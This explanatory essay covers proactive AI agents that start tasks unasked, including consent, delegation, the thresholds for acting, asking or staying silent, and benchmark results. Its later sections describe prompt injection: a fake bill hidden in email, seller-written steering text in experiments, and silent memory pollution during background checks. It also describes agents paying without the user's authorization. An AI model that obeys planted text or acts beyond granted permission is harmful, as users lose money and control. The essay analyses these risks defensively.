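# AI assistants that start tasks on their own: identity, consent and oversight

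## What changes when an assistant stops waiting for a request

A proactive agent is an AI system that uses context to decide for itself whether and when to begin a task for a user. Context is whatever the system observes or remembers about the user's situation, such as messages, calendar, location, sensor readings and past behaviour. A request-driven assistant begins a task only when a user asks. The ChatGPT of 2022 was request-driven. It answered each message and did nothing until the next one. In September 2026, Meta released Muse and OpenAI released dots, both proactive agents for individual users.

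An assistant can do a great deal of work on its own and still start only when asked. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, explained agents to newspaper readers with the example of email. A chatbot helps to word a reply, whereas an agent could in theory receive a coworker's message, work out what the user might want to say, and send the answer. The agent in this example takes over sending the reply, which the user could have ordered, but the new part is that it also decides a reply is due. The initiation decision is this choice, made without any request, between doing nothing, asking the user and acting.

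### What makes an action proactive

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of research on such systems, define proactivity relative to what the user has already specified, through a current request or a preset rule. The specification may fix an action completely, name only a loose objective, or be empty. An intervention by the system is proactive if it meets four conditions:

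1. The system itself introduces something that the specification did not entail, such as an opportunity to help, a moment to begin, a sub-goal, a search for information or a commitment to some outside action.
2. It had a real alternative, for instance staying silent or simply completing the task as specified.
3. It chose on the basis of beliefs about the user's objective, the surroundings and the consequences.
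4. Its objective includes a benefit that the user endorses, or one that belongs to a shared task.

A timer rings without a new request, but it fails this test because the user already chose when it would ring. A standing order for the rent fails for the same reason. But if a user tells an assistant to "keep the household bills under control", almost everything it does will involve a choice that the instruction did not settle. The last condition rules out a notification whose only purpose is to pull a user back into an app. That seems right, though the condition is hard to apply from outside, because the user sees only the notification and has to guess its purpose.

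A thermostat is a harder case than a timer because it responds to its surroundings. It measures the room and runs the boiler until the temperature reaches the set level, without anyone asking. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, explains why such feedback falls short of proactive agency. Feedback accounts for how a system pursues a target once the target is active, but not for which of several possible targets matters now, whether the system has the authority to pursue it, or whether it should act, inquire, wait or hold back. Ferreira calls this the activation problem. A thermostat's owner solves it by setting the temperature, but a proactive agent has to solve it again whenever something new turns up.

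The two accounts do not quite agree on where proactivity starts. Tang and colleagues do not require long-term memory or continuous sensing, so an assistant can count as proactive if it stops to consider whether to ask a clarifying question or go ahead with a vague request. Ferreira's narrower definition requires the agent to follow a situation over time and judge what it observes against standing commitments, without an instruction at that moment. The narrower definition matters most for consent because such an agent may act when the user is absent, whereas a user who gets a clarifying question in the middle of a conversation is there to answer it.

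Tang and colleagues also sort what a system can do at any moment into four modes: staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. Assisting means offering information or a draft that the user may reject. Acting means using tools, committing resources or changing something in the outside world. Much of the recent change in these products has been a move from assisting to acting.

### From context-aware computing to dots

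The idea is about thirty years old. In 1994 the computer scientists Bill Schilit, Norman Adams and Roy Want described "context-aware" software, which used the locations of people and devices and could follow if-then rules when those changed. Such rules were still elaborate timers, because somebody wrote both the trigger and the action beforehand. Pattie Maes, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further in the same year with software agents that recorded how a user handled mail and meetings, compared each new case with stored ones, and calculated a confidence level for their predictions of what the user would do. An agent suggested an action if its confidence was above a threshold set by the user, and carried out the action itself if its confidence was above a second, higher threshold.

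Language models made this far more practical because they can process an ordinary email and infer reasonably well what it calls for. In January 2025 LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, began to promote "ambient agents", which respond to a stream of events, such as incoming mail, instead of messages in a chat window. Ferreira classifies a system as reactive if it simply runs whenever an outside trigger like this arrives. An ambient agent becomes proactive when it can decide not to act on an email it has read.

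Companies use "proactive" more loosely than Tang and colleagues, who exclude choosing the means for a task that someone else has set. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) presented a system with its own computer that was "proactively choosing from a toolbox of agentic skills". The announcement's opening examples are all requests, such as one to plan and buy the ingredients of a Japanese breakfast for four. Isa Fulford of OpenAI said in an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital that users still initiated every task, and that in future the agent should do things without being asked.

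ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI released as a preview on 25 September 2025, was a first step in that direction. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), the feature did research every night based on the user's chats, feedback and stored memory, as well as Gmail and Google Calendar if the user had connected them. In the morning it presented the results as a set of cards, which might include a draft agenda for a meeting or a reminder to buy a birthday present. Pulse ran on a fixed schedule but selected its own subjects, which is enough to meet the definition above. If a user asked for a roundup of local events every Friday, however, producing that roundup was ordinary automation.

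Pulse could assist but did not act, so its mistakes did little harm. OpenAI warned that users might get tips for a project they had already finished, which they could ignore. Simo described OpenAI's larger ambition in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, writing that most agents "still need to be told what to do" and that the real breakthrough would be assistants that help people reach their goals without waiting for a prompt. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* also saw a possible beginning of more proactive assistants, but asked how often anyone wants a language model to interrupt them.

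A year later, on 8 September 2026, Meta announced Muse, an agent that can carry out tasks. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described it as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent has a dedicated computer and browser, works across the apps a person uses every day, and learns from conversations. It makes suggestions unprompted and can act on a detail the person mentioned only once. It might turn a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list. It keeps working after the person closes the app, and asks for approval before it sends an email or buys something.

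OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which it calls "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots*. In *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, Fried (2026) reported from the launch that users give a dot a goal and set boundaries for what it can do alone, and that the dot then works in the background and contacts them when it needs attention or more detail. The Japanese edition of the launch statement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), says that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and that the real value of dots lies in work that arrives before the user has thought of asking for it.

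At first, individuals needed the expensive Pro subscription to use dots. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that dots took a lot of computing power and that a small release would show how people really used them. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus subscription worldwide, at no extra cost. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that they will "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot catches an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, a dot notices, without being asked, that a television the user bought some weeks ago now costs $300 less and checks the shop's price-match policy, but it needs the user's approval before it requests a refund. These examples are promotional, so they are a better guide to what OpenAI wants dots to do than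 to how reliably they do it.

### What a user does by asking

Suppose Ana has an assistant with access to her mail and her bank. With a request-driven assistant, she types an instruction to pay that day's €84 electricity bill from her current account. A proactive assistant finds the bill in her mail while she sleeps, without being asked. Because she has paid every earlier one, it infers that she wants this one paid too and prepares the payment.

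The amount and the recipient may be the same in both versions, but Ana did four things by typing one line on Tuesday evening, and she did none of them in the other version.

Ana's instruction named the goal. Without it, the assistant can only infer that she wants to pay the bill. It is probably right, but she may be disputing the bill, or it may be her flatmate's turn to pay, and her emails might not mention either.

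Ana's instruction authorized a single payment and expired with it. Tang and colleagues rightly hold that even a good guess about what she wants can't replace her authorization. In their model, the system keeps its beliefs about the user separate from a ledger of permissions, which records what the user has authorized, for which purposes, and until when. Every piece of feedback changes the beliefs, but the ledger changes only when the system has verified that the user consented, altered the scope of a permission or withdrew it. A year of Ana's paying her bills on time can therefore make the assistant more certain that she wants the next one paid without changing what it has permission to do.

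Ana also showed that she was present. She was awake, with her phone in her hand, and could answer a question or stop if something on the screen looked odd. Banks and shops rely on this more than they may realise. For most of the history of online banking, it was reasonable to assume that a person had just typed the password on a login page.

Ana's instruction also gave a standard for judging the result. If €840 leaves the account, or the money goes to the gas company, anyone can compare the payment with the instruction and see that it is wrong. Without an instruction, the obvious thing to compare the payment with is the assistant's own record of what it inferred Ana wanted, and an error in that inference will appear in both the record and the payment.

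People often make vague requests, and one like "sort out my bills" serves most of these purposes badly. Proactive agents also have some instructions to work from. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes users setting goals and defining what a dot may do on its own. A goal that Ana set in March carries some information about what she wants in November, and perhaps some authority. But it doesn't show that she is there at three in the morning, and it is a loose standard for judging one particular payment. What is lost without a request therefore grows with the distance between the last thing the user said and what the agent does.

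### Who is acting, and what they may do

Computer security had terms for parts of this problem long before AI agents existed. Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request, and authorization means establishing what that party may do. When Ana logs in to her bank, she authenticates herself, and the bank then applies the rule that she may spend only from her own account. The distinction hardly matters while Ana is at the keyboard, because she can do more or less as she likes with her own money. It matters a lot when an agent contacts the bank for her, because the bank could know for certain which agent it was and still not know what Ana had allowed that agent to do.

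An agent can deal with a user's bank by delegation or by impersonation. Under delegation it acts under its own identity, with authority that a named user has granted it, so the bank sees "Ana's assistant, on behalf of Ana". Under impersonation it uses Ana's own credentials, and the bank cannot tell it from Ana. Dots show signs of both. Ortiz reports that they can now sign in to websites with passwords the user has stored, which is impersonation as far as the login goes, however safely the passwords are kept. They will also soon get their own email addresses, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Someone who receives a message from such an address can at least see that the user did not write it, but the address does not show what the user has authorized, so it provides only part of what delegation requires.

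*GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a commentary on ChatGPT agent, quotes a remark by Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, who had looked into hiring a human assistant. She found that hardly any existing arrangements support partial permissions. An assistant can either act fully in your name, and could then defraud you, or do little that is useful. Askell wondered whether AI agents would change that.

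The usual technical way to grant something in between is an access token, a short-lived digital credential that a service accepts as proof of granted authority. It works like a hotel key card, which opens one room until checkout. Ana's bank could issue her assistant a token that lets it read bills and prepare payments but not send them. The assistant would never need her password, and she could cancel the token without changing anything else. The protection depends on how finely the bank divides its permissions, because a token that covers "payments" in general isn't much better than the password.

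None of this helps if an assistant with the right identity and permissions is pursuing a goal that somebody else supplied. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. The email with Ana's bill might contain a line, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system that reads it to pay a different account. Request-driven assistants are vulnerable too, but the planted text has no effect until the user asks for something that involves reading it. With an agent that goes through the mail at night, the arrival of the message can trigger the attack.

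Each of the mechanisms that stand in for a request takes over some part of what Ana did by typing her instruction:

| Mechanism | What it has to supply in place of the request | The question in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation decision | The goal | Does she want this bill paid, and does she want it paid now? |
| Defences against prompt injection | Assurance that the goal is the user's own | Who wrote the email, and what else is in it? |
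| Separate identity for the agent, with delegation and access tokens | Authority that others can check, and honesty about who is present | Can the bank tell that Ana is asleep and an agent has logged in? |
| Standing permission (consent in advance for a class of future actions) | Authority | Has she ever agreed to payments of this kind and size? |
| Action gate (a check outside the agent's main model that every outgoing action must pass) | Enforcement of that authority, and a standard before the fact | Does this payment stay within what she agreed to? |
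| Approval request (a question to the user before one particular action) | The user's presence, and with it fresh authority | Can the payment wait until she wakes up? |
| Monitoring, undoing and revocation (withdrawing authority granted earlier) | A standard after the fact | If her flatmate has already paid, can she get the money back? |
| Legal responsibility | An answer for losses when the rest has failed | Who bears the cost of a payment that she never requested? |

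The approval request comes closest to restoring the missing request, since a user who reads a proposed payment and agrees to it has very nearly asked for it. But it also removes most of the convenience, and Ana would soon uninstall an assistant that woke her for every bill. The other mechanisms exist largely so that the assistant can ask her less often. Nearly all of them, however, limit or check an action that the system has already selected. The initiation decision alone selects that action from a mailbox full of things that Ana may or may not care about.

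## How the system decides to act, ask or stay silent

Ana's mailbox on Tuesday night holds the electricity bill, two newsletters, a message from her sister and a reminder from the dentist. For each item, a proactive agent has to estimate whether Ana wants something done, then decide whether to do it, ask her or leave it alone. The standard account of this choice is *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, which describes a program with a much more modest task than paying bills.

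### From signals to a probability

The program, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft's mail and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut used the text to calculate the probability that the user would want to schedule an appointment or see the calendar. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user a question, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. Horvitz's team trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut also kept learning during use. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, it stored that message as another relevant example.

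A current agent can use far more information. *ProactiveMobile* (Kong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the signals on a phone into the user's profile and habits, the state of the device, outside circumstances such as the weather or a public holiday, and the user's most recent actions. For Ana, the useful signals might be the bill, its due date and a year of payments to the same company. Other people write some of these signals, and may do so to make the agent act.

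The agent uses the signals to form a candidate goal, such as "pay this bill tonight", and to estimate the probability *p* that Ana has that goal. Tang and colleagues point out that most moments in a continuous stream of observations contain no occasion for help, so an agent must first pick out the few that do.

### The expected-utility rule

Horvitz starts from four possible outcomes. The user either has the goal or does not, and the system either acts or does not. Each outcome gets a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of an option is the average over the two cases, weighted by their probabilities:

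- Acting: *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)
- Not acting: *p* × u(no action, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(no action, unwanted)

The system should take the option with the higher value. The value of each option is a straight line when plotted against *p*, and the two lines cross at a threshold probability that Horvitz calls *p\**. If *B* is what the user gains from a wanted action, compared with no action, and *C* is what the user loses from an unwanted one, then *p\** = *C* / (*B* + *C*). If the loss is four times the gain, the system should act only when *p* is above 0.8.

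The system can also ask the user first. A needless question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but asking before a wanted action is slightly worse than just acting. Asking therefore tends to be the best choice when the probability that the user wants the action is in the middle range, and the system needs two thresholds, one for asking and a higher one for acting.

*When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of always-on assistants, reduces the decision to one rule: intervene if and only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. The survey covers devices such as smart glasses, where the obvious harm is interruption. For an agent with access to a bank account, the cost must also include the risk of a wrong payment. An finds that two bodies of research have developed almost separately. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers worked out the cost of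 interruption rigorously but had no software that could do much for the user. Developers of the more capable agents of 2024 to 2026 have rediscovered that cost only in fragments.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that silence about Ana's bill is worth 0, a right action is worth 10, a wrong action is worth −40, and asking a question subtracts 1. If *p* is the probability that Ana wants the bill paid, asking is worth 10*p* − 1, because she gets the benefit only when she wants the bill paid but has to deal with the question either way. This assumes that she answers correctly and the agent does as she says. Acting without asking is worth 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*), or 50*p* − 40.

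Asking is better than staying silent when *p* is above 0.1, and acting is better than asking only when *p* is above 0.975. The last column of the table shows the results if Ana can undo a wrong payment, which reduces its cost to her from 40 to 4.

| *p* | Silence | Ask | Act | Act, with undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.5 | −37.5 | −3.3 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 4 | −15 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 8.6 |
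| 0.99 | 0 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 9.86 |

At *p* = 0.9, acting is better than staying silent but clearly worse than asking. An agent that could only act or stay silent would start acting at *p* = 0.8, where one payment in five would be wrong.

The value of a right action does not affect the choice between asking and acting, because Ana gets her 10 in both cases. The agent should ask when the risk of a mistake outweighs the certain nuisance of a question. With a wrong action at 40 and a question at 1, it should act only if the chance of error is below one in forty. Undo raises the tolerable chance of error to one in four, so the acting threshold falls to 0.75. The agent can therefore act on its own far more often when mistakes are easy to undo, provided that the undo works.

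However, if waking Ana carries a penalty of 8, the two thresholds meet at 0.8, and at any higher penalty asking is never the best option. The agent then acts from 0.8 upward, whereas it would otherwise have asked up to 0.975. By this arithmetic, a system that assigns a high penalty to interrupting its user will act without permission more often.

The solution is usually to wait. Tang and colleagues stress that silence has its own value because the agent can still observe more and intervene later. If the bill is due on Friday, the agent can wait until breakfast to ask, for a penalty of 1, and lose almost nothing. Waiting is worth much less if the bill is due at midnight.

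An agent can also prepare while it waits. In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts upcoming needs and gathers relevant material while the user is away. It then presents the result at once, holds it for a later reply, or stores it silently. In 200 simulated scenarios, it needed 14.8% fewer conversational turns to finish than a system that waited for requests. If the system guesses wrong and stores the result silently, it wastes some computing power but doesn't take up the user's attention.

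Tang and colleagues also exclude some options before comparing the rest. The agent cannot take an action that the user has not authorized, whatever its expected utility, or one whose chance of severe loss exceeds a fixed limit. At *p* = 0.99, a payment that Ana never permitted would have the highest score, 9.5, but this restriction rules it out, so the agent can at most ask her.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

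The rule needs a well-calibrated *p*, meaning that of all the cases to which the agent assigns 90%, about 90% turn out as predicted. Suppose the agent assigns 0.98 to each of a hundred bills, but Ana wanted only 90 of them paid. It pays them all, for an average value of 5, when asking would have averaged 8. If she wanted only 75 paid, the average is −2.5, and she would have been better off without the agent. The problem is worst near the acting threshold, where errors should be rare and are therefore hard to count. Telling 98% from 95% with any confidence takes hundreds of comparable decisions, more than Ana's bills provide in a year.

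*PRISM* (2026) reports that a threshold calculated from how harmful each kind of error is did worse than a fixed one when the underlying probabilities were uncalibrated. The calculated threshold caught only 38.54% of the needs, and 40.32% of its interventions were false alarms.

It is also hard to estimate how much harm each mistake does. If Ana's account is nearly empty and her rent goes out tomorrow, a wrong payment may be as bad as 200 needless questions, which moves the acting threshold to 0.995. Horvitz expected such shifts, since unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and missing help does more harm when the user is in a hurry. LookOut let users set the utilities or, more simply, the two thresholds. But hardly anyone knows how many needless questions are as bad as one wrong payment, so most people would probably keep the defaults. Some of the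 harm also falls on people who don't choose the settings, such as a flatmate who has already paid the same bill.

These calculations assume that the utilities are the user's. Suppose the provider gains 2 whenever the agent contacts Ana, perhaps because active users are more likely to renew. If the provider adds that gain to the calculation, asking is worth 10*p* + 1, which is above zero even when *p* is zero, so the agent never has a reason to stay silent. If the provider instead counts only 8 of the loss from a wrong action, because Ana bears the rest, the acting threshold falls from 0.975 to 0.875.

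Training can produce this without anyone intending it. Tang and colleagues warn against using visible acceptance as the reward. A system trained that way will favour moments when people easily say yes, and a high acceptance rate may only reflect persuasive defaults. The system also gets no feedback on the needs it missed, since users can't accept or reject a suggestion that never appeared. Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* that engagement alone is an insufficient measure of success. The provider can also have a reason to want fewer actions, since on a flat subscription every extra action by a dot costs OpenAI money.

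### Unwanted starts and missed needs

An agent can err by starting a task when the user wants no help, or by staying silent when the user needs it. Raising the threshold for acting reduces unwanted starts but increases missed needs. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate these two errors, and when needs are rare, a system that never acts will score very well.

Kong and colleagues' benchmark, ProactiveMobile, lets researchers count the two errors separately. It has 3,660 test items from 14 everyday scenarios. About half describe the user's recent actions in text, and the rest show them as screenshots. A model must use this context to produce either nothing or an executable sequence drawn from 63 functions. Each item that calls for help has up to three acceptable answers, because more than one kind of help may be reasonable. In the first tests, OpenAI's o1 succeeded on 17.02% of items and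 GPT-5 on 11.37%, while a much smaller model that Kong and colleagues trained for the task succeeded on 20.82%.

*Perceive Before Reasoning* (Ding, Hong and colleagues, 2026) splits the decision between two models. A very small model first estimates whether any intervention is needed. If its score is below a threshold, the system stays silent. Otherwise, a model about ninety times larger decides what to do, and it can still decide to stay silent. In the table, the false-trigger rate is the share of items needing no help in which the system started something anyway.

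| System | Success | False triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.03% | 61.11% |
| o3 | 30.87% | 31.61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.24% | 26.11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.69% | 23.84% |
| Kong and colleagues' trained model | 20.82% | 13.76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the benchmark | 34.56% | 13.49% |
| Ding and colleagues' two-stage system | 41.15% | 7.21% |

Much of the rise in success from 20.82% to 41.15% that Ding and colleagues emphasise comes from a newer base model. Qwen3.5-9B, the base of their larger model, already reached 34.56% with ordinary training on the benchmark. When they removed the small first-stage model, success fell to 38.33% and false triggers rose to 10.38%, so the separate first stage helps mostly by preventing unwanted starts.

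The average also combines two very different success rates, 65.15% on the text items and only 17.19% on those with screenshots. The system stayed silent on 34.8% of the screenshot items although it should have offered help.

On its own, the first stage let through 169 of the 1,250 items that needed no help and blocked 239 of the 2,410 that did. Ding and colleagues chose the threshold that let through the fewest unwanted starts while still catching at least 90% of needs in development data. Someone who cared mainly about preventing wrong payments would set a limit on unwanted starts first. The chosen threshold was 0.78, but when they repeated the training five times and chose a threshold for each run, the average was 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.24. A score of 0.78 from this model therefore cannot be read as a 78% chance that the user needs help.

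Two thirds of the test items contain a need, a far higher share than on an ordinary day. Suppose only one moment in fifty contains a need and the first stage makes errors at the same rates. Out of 1,000 moments, it would catch 18 of the 20 needs and let through about 130 unwanted starts, so roughly seven in eight of its interventions would be unwanted. At the full system's false-trigger rate, the second stage would reduce the unwanted starts to about 70. This is why Tang and colleagues want developers to report how common needs are in the data and how many false interventions occur per hour.

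Published error rates can also measure different things. The false-alarm rate in *PRISM* is the share of interventions that were unwanted. It fell from 50.22% for an earlier specialised model to 22.94%. Neither figure is comparable with the 7.21% above, which is a share of the moments when silence was right.

*π-BENCH* (2026) focuses on missed needs. It consists of 100 tasks for five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Most tasks open with a vague request that leaves out some of the user's requirements, 524 in all. The agent may satisfy a requirement without being told, or ask a question that brings it out. The proactivity score is the share of requirements the agent handles in either way, and the simulated user eventually supplies the rest. A separate completeness score measures whether the finished work meets a checklist.

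Across nine models, proactivity ranged from 43.1% for Kimi K2.5 to 67.0% for GPT-5.4. Completeness varied less, from 52.1% to 67.6%, and Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6%, so a model can do decent work while leaving the user to spell out what they want. When the researchers removed the earlier sessions with the user that a task depended on, proactivity fell by 9.5 percentage points on average and completeness by 2.5.

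These results are limited evidence about agents that act unasked. GPT-5.4 played the users and graded the open-ended work, although audits by experts and other models disagreed with the automated judgments in under 4% of cases. More importantly, the proactivity score doesn't penalize unwanted initiative, and it gives the same credit for asking as for acting. That scoring is reasonable for the layout of a document, but in the worked example, asking can mean a loss of 1 and acting a loss of 40.

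### Timing and interruption

An agent can correctly judge that a user needs help but offer it at a bad time. Horvitz's team recorded how long several LookOut users spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves. The delay grew with the length of the message, slowly at first, then steeply, before levelling off. LookOut used this pattern to hold back its offers until the user had probably finished reading.

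More recent work treats the right time to intervene as a range. *FLUID* (2026) defines a window for each intervention, which opens when the user finishes speaking or first shows a need, and closes when help would no longer be useful. It checked these windows in a human study that separated the timing of help from its content. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier tests for typically allowing only one correct moment. It keeps the agent's contribution to a group chat fixed and compares the timing with participants' preferences. Timing is harder in a group because one remark interrupts everybody.

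The form of an interruption matters too. In the user study for *Jarvis* (2026), a voice agent for group conversations, the agent at first spoke up whenever it had something to add, and later raised a virtual hand and waited for permission. The average rating for being "not intrusive" rose from 3.57 to 4.70, while ratings of whether it spoke at an appropriate moment hardly changed. Participants always used the hand-raising version second, so some of the improvement may come from their getting used to the agent. Still, the result suggests that designers can make interruptions less intrusive without improving their timing.

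Du and Lee (2025), in *Sensible Agent*, compared a proactive assistant in an augmented-reality headset with one that waited for voice commands. Ten participants went through 12 scenarios, such as reading a menu or shopping for groceries. The proactive version offered a suggestion, which the user could accept with a nod or another small gesture. Participants rated its mental demand at 21.1 out of 100, against 65.0 for voice commands, and their preference for it at 6.0 out of 7, against 3.8. But it was slower, taking 28.5 seconds per interaction compared with 16.4, because the user had to confirm each suggestion. People may therefore accept a delay if it saves them from formulating a request. However, the scenarios were built around occasions for help, so the study is better evidence of how little effort a well-designed question can require than of how annoying an assistant that is often wrong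 would be.

### What a correct guess leaves open

An agent that guessed Ana's needs correctly 99% of the time might still do much that she objected to. She needs the electricity bill paid, but perhaps from the joint account, or after she has queried the meter reading. Tang and colleagues reject a gate that considers need alone, because a poorly chosen or risky action can be worth much less than a good one even when the probability of need is the same. *PRISM* comes somewhat closer to what matters by estimating the probability that the user would accept the intervention.

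Even a perfect prediction of what Ana will do would not show what she wants an agent to do for her. An agent might predict with near certainty that she will send her brother an angry reply tonight, but she may want to write it herself, or she may be glad in the morning that she didn't send one.

In both ProactiveMobile and *Proactive Agent*, someone other than the user decided whether a guess was correct. For ProactiveMobile, six language models proposed the needs, another model grouped the proposals and picked the most representative, and trained annotators checked the results. At least two of three annotators had to agree on each item. This careful process cost $210,000, but it establishes only that an intervention would be sensible for someone in that situation, since no actual owner of the phone accepted it. For *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators accept or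 reject proposed help and trained a model to imitate their judgments. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) adds that earlier tests of proactivity mostly stop at predicting an intention or ranking suggestions, before anything is carried out.

The user needs to know whether the intervention left them better off than silence would have. If Ana would have paid the bill at breakfast anyway, the agent has saved her a minute and exposed her to the risk of a wrong payment. Tang and colleagues cite research in which a system predicted failures accurately but still lowered the overall success rate, because its interventions sometimes spoiled attempts that would have succeeded. Of the 13 benchmarks and studies they compare, 11 measured no outcome for a human user, and none followed individual users over the long term.

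According to An, mobile health apps randomize whether to intervene at each decision point, and researchers then compare a validated short-term outcome with and without the intervention. General assistants have no agreed outcome of that kind, so developers cannot yet train them directly on whether an intervention was worth making.

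## When other people can write the context that triggers an action

On Wednesday night a fraudster sends Ana an electricity bill that looks like her earlier ones, is due by midnight and lists the fraudster's account number. The expected-utility rule gives Ana little protection, because the fraudster wrote most of the evidence that the agent puts into it. The bill's familiar look raises the agent's estimate of *p*, the probability that she wants it paid, and the deadline makes it seem risky to wait until breakfast. Good calibration doesn't help much either, because it is measured as an average over past messages, and the fraudster designed this one to produce a high *p*.

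### What senders can influence

A request-driven assistant can also pay a false bill, but Ana's typed instruction at least gives a standard for judging the payment. A proactive agent starts the task when the bill arrives and infers the goal from the bill itself, so the false payment matches that goal.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that wakes at intervals to check mail, messages and news feeds. When a user asks a question and the agent searches for an answer, the user will probably see a source and can reject it. In a background check, the agent reads things the user may never see, and by default it doesn't notify the user if it concludes that nothing needs attention. In the paper's worst-case ratings, email, workplace chat and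 social platforms all bring in outside text often and require little of an attacker. Calendar invitations arrive less often, but they require just as little and let the sender choose the victim.

### Three decisions to steer

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) divides proactive assistance into three decisions. The agent first decides whether what it observes warrants waking up and intervening. It then selects which of the user's private information to use. Finally, it forms a proposal with an option, a reason it suits this user, and perhaps an offer of further help. In Ana's case, the false bill could wake the agent, prompt it to look up her payment history, and lead it to propose paying.

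The attacker in the experiments was a seller who could write only the text about its own product that the agent would read. The seller could not see the user's data, change the published facts about any product, or alter the agent's instructions and permissions. The 144 test cases covered 24 kinds of decision, such as choosing a grocery membership, each with two user profiles and three levels of difficulty. Each case offered three products. The seller's product always met the user's basic requirements, but in a third of the cases it was plainly worse than its rivals. Every case ran once with neutral text and once with text meant to steer the agent.

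Wang and colleagues ran the cases in three existing research systems, with GPT-5 as the main assistant and six language models each simulating the user in turn. The table gives averages over the six simulated users, with neutral text first and steering text second.

| System | Distinctive feature | Agent recommended the product | User chose the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | Apps whose state changes as the user works | 42.9% → 99.8% | 9.5% → 86.9% |
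| TGL | A separate decision on whether to wake | 47.5% → 95.6% | 15.9% → 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | Retrieval of memories about the user | 36.0% → 73.5% | 27.0% → 60.6% |

When the product was plainly worse and the text was neutral, no simulated user chose it. With steering, between 12.5% and 89.6% chose it, depending on the system and the model playing the user.

The 77-point rise in PARE probably overstates the effect on an assistant that already personalizes well. With neutral text, GPT-5 almost never connected the seller's product to the user's notes in PARE, and the GPT-5 user chose none of the three products in nearly two thirds of cases. The steering text made the agent consult the notes, which would have improved almost any proposal. Five other assistants already made that connection in many of the neutral cases, and their average rise in each system was between 27 and 33 points.

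A seller who knows nothing about the user can still have a large effect. In PARE, with GPT-5 playing both assistant and user, steering the agent towards the product raised the share of users who chose it from 11.8% to 43.8%. When the agent also had to justify the product using the user's own notes, the share reached 79.9%. The seller never saw those notes, so a safeguard that checks only for leaks of private data would not detect this.

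Steering worked less well on users who had good reasons to refuse. In 25 longer tasks, such as a request to publish a private thank-you message as a testimonial, agents supported the outsider's goal in many more conversations with steering, across all five pairings of assistant and user. But the user fully agreed in only 12 of 125 conversations, up from 5.

All the users were language models, so these rates cannot predict how often real people would give in. The simulated users had also already asked the agent to help with a decision. TGL kept its waking stage, and Wang and colleagues counted the cases in which it stayed silent, but they did not attack that stage or test any defence. The experiments are therefore good evidence that outsiders can steer the second and third decisions. The case that outsiders can also steer the first rests mostly on how the systems work, since an agent that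 responds to mail has to process a message to find out whether it matters.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave computer security a name for the assistant's predicament. It describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write to that directory.

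Every permission check worked as designed. Hardy's explanation was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, but no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a solution based on capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and carry the right to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with the company's capability and its debugging output with one supplied by the customer. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not then damage it.

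Ana's assistant is a deputy in this sense because it has permission to pay from her account and the fraudster doesn't. The fraudster can supply an account number and so obtain a payment that the bank would have refused if a stranger had requested it. The bank can check the assistant's identity and its permission to pay, and it will find both valid.

Capabilities would help here too. Ana could give the assistant one that allows payments only to the electricity company, at an account she has confirmed. A false bill might still trigger an unnecessary payment to the real company, but no money would go to the fraudster. But the assistant could not pay a new supplier, or follow a genuine change of bank details, until Ana had confirmed it.

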